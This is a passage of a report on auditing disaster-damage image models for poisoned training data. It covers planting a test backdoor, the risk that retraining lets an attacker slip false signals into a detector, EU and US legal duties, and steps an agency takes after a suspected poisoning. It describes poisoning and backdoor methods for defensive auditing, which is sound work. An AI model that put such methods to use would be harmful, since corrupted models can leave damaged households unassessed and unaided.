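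The auditors then train a model on the marked copy to test the later checks. If the model learns the square but neither the verified set nor the district comparison detects it, the agency knows that this kind of attack would get past them. If the model doesn't learn the square, the auditors have tested only the reviewers and shouldn't conclude that the model is resistant. The TNO and Shanghai experiments also failed to plant reliable backdoors, but a more skilled attacker might succeed.

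The test needs written permission and a computer with no connection to the live system, because marked images that reach the live store could poison the next model. The auditors keep a list of the marked images' hashes. Afterwards, they delete the copy and the trained model and search the live store for those hashes. The list should include perceptual hashes so that the search also finds resized versions of the images.

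### Every retraining

An audit covers one version of a model, and its conclusions may no longer hold once the model is retrained on new data. Vassilev and colleagues give an example from industrial control systems, where operators often retrain attack detectors on data from the running plant. An attacker can feed false sensor signals into that data so that the retrained detector treats similar signals as normal during a real attack. An attacker could do the same with river gauges if a flood agency retrained its anomaly detector on their readings.

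One older defence is to train a model with and without each new example and reject the example if it lowers accuracy. This would require thousands of training runs for a large image set, but an agency could test each contributor's images as a batch instead. With new images from five contributors, it could train one model on all the images and five more that each leave out one contributor's, then compare recall by district on the verified set. If recall for mobile homes rises from 60% to 90% when one contributor's images are left out, the agency can inspect those images first.

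Two models trained on the same data can differ by a few points, so the agency should repeat the runs before it blames a contributor. A backdoor would probably still pass this test. The reviewer should also record which images and labels changed since the last version and who approved the changes. The agency should keep previous versions in case it needs to return to one.

### What the law requires and what is only advice

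The European Union's AI Act mentions data poisoning by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk AI systems must include, "where appropriate", measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attempts to manipulate the training data. For systems that keep learning in use, developers must also reduce the risk that biased output feeds into later operation. The article doesn't require a particular test or set a maximum error rate for poisoned data.

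These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses on the Act's own list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Systems already in use before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A flood agency that buys a high-risk system in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years to comply.

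Not every drone model will count as high-risk. The high-risk list includes access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so a model that decides which households receive flood relief may well be covered, while one that only maps standing water is less likely to be.

The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. Because the use must be exclusive, the exemption probably doesn't cover a civilian rescue service's use of a drone model it shares with the army.

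In the United States, the main federal duties come from OMB memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect critical infrastructure or people's rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and provide human oversight. Someone who wasn't involved in developing the system must review the impact assessment. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

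The minimum practices don't mention data poisoning. The memorandum's list of risks includes tricking a model into misclassifying an input, but its definition of those risks excludes risks to the security of training data. Other federal rules on information security still apply, but an agency could complete every high-impact requirement without looking for poisoned images.

An agency may also be able to avoid the high-impact category. The memorandum presumes that emergency services and decisions on federal benefits are high-impact uses, and human oversight alone doesn't exempt a system. However, a use is high-impact only if the model's output is a principal basis for the decision. FEMA confirms damage estimates visually before it supports a disaster declaration, so it could argue that the model only informs the decision. The federal personnel office used similar leeway in August 2026, when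 it advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026).

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. The Departments of Homeland Security and Transportation, which include FEMA and the Federal Highway Administration, had neither posted updated inventories nor replied to FedScoop's questions.

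M-25-21 binds federal agencies but not counties. OMB's *Ensuring Government Use of Secure Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), which addresses information security risks when civilian agencies buy drones, also covers recipients of federal funds, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). A county that buys drones with a federal grant should check whether these rules apply to its grant.

The technical guidance on poisoning is mostly voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues state that their NIST report creates no legal requirement, and the Canadian drone guidance and the "AI Data Security" sheet are also advice. TS 104 223, the baseline security requirements for AI systems that the European standards organisation ETSI published in 2025, is also voluntary for suppliers. An agency can make any of this advice binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract. For a county buying a damage model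 next year, a clause that guarantees access to training records and an independent test would probably do more to prevent poisoning than any current law.

### After a suspected attack

Suppose inspectors visit 100 unflagged homes in the worst-hit district and find that ten are damaged, and the auditors trace the problem to labels from one contractor. The agency should first copy the suspect images, labels, logs and model to storage that the contractor can't reach. Deleting the false labels straight away would destroy evidence, and a federal agency might also break the rules on disposing of records.

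The agency then quarantines everything from that contractor, including labels that look correct, until someone has checked it. If the agency has used the poisoned model's output to label newer images, it has to quarantine those labels too. It should stop automatic payments and refusals based on the model, but rescue crews can't wait for an investigation. They can keep using the map if someone also looks through the photographs of homes the model left unflagged.

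The previous version of the model may also be poisoned. If the contractor's first labels arrived in March and the agency retrained the model in April and July, both retrained versions may be affected, and the agency should go back to the one from before March and test it on the verified set before relying on it. If no earlier version exists, the agency can train a new one without the quarantined data, or assess homes by hand in the meantime. Vassilev and colleagues also mention "poison forensics", a technique for finding the root cause of an attack.

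The agency next has to find every decision that relied on an affected version. In the district, rerunning the older model would restore about 60 flags and bring the total back to 220. It would still miss the 20 damaged homes that it missed before the attack. To find those, inspectors would have to visit the 780 homes that remain unflagged, which would take about 260 hours at 20 minutes each. That seems a reasonable amount of work after an attack on a single district, but not for a whole state.

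OMB requires federal agencies to offer people affected by high-impact AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. But a household that the model left unflagged may never have received a refusal, so it may not know there is anything to appeal. The county should write to all 840 unflagged households in the district, explain that the damage assessment was unreliable and tell them how to request a visit. It should also warn other agencies that use the same labels or model, since their maps may contain the same error. The county can send these messages before investigators know whether the contractor acted deliberately.
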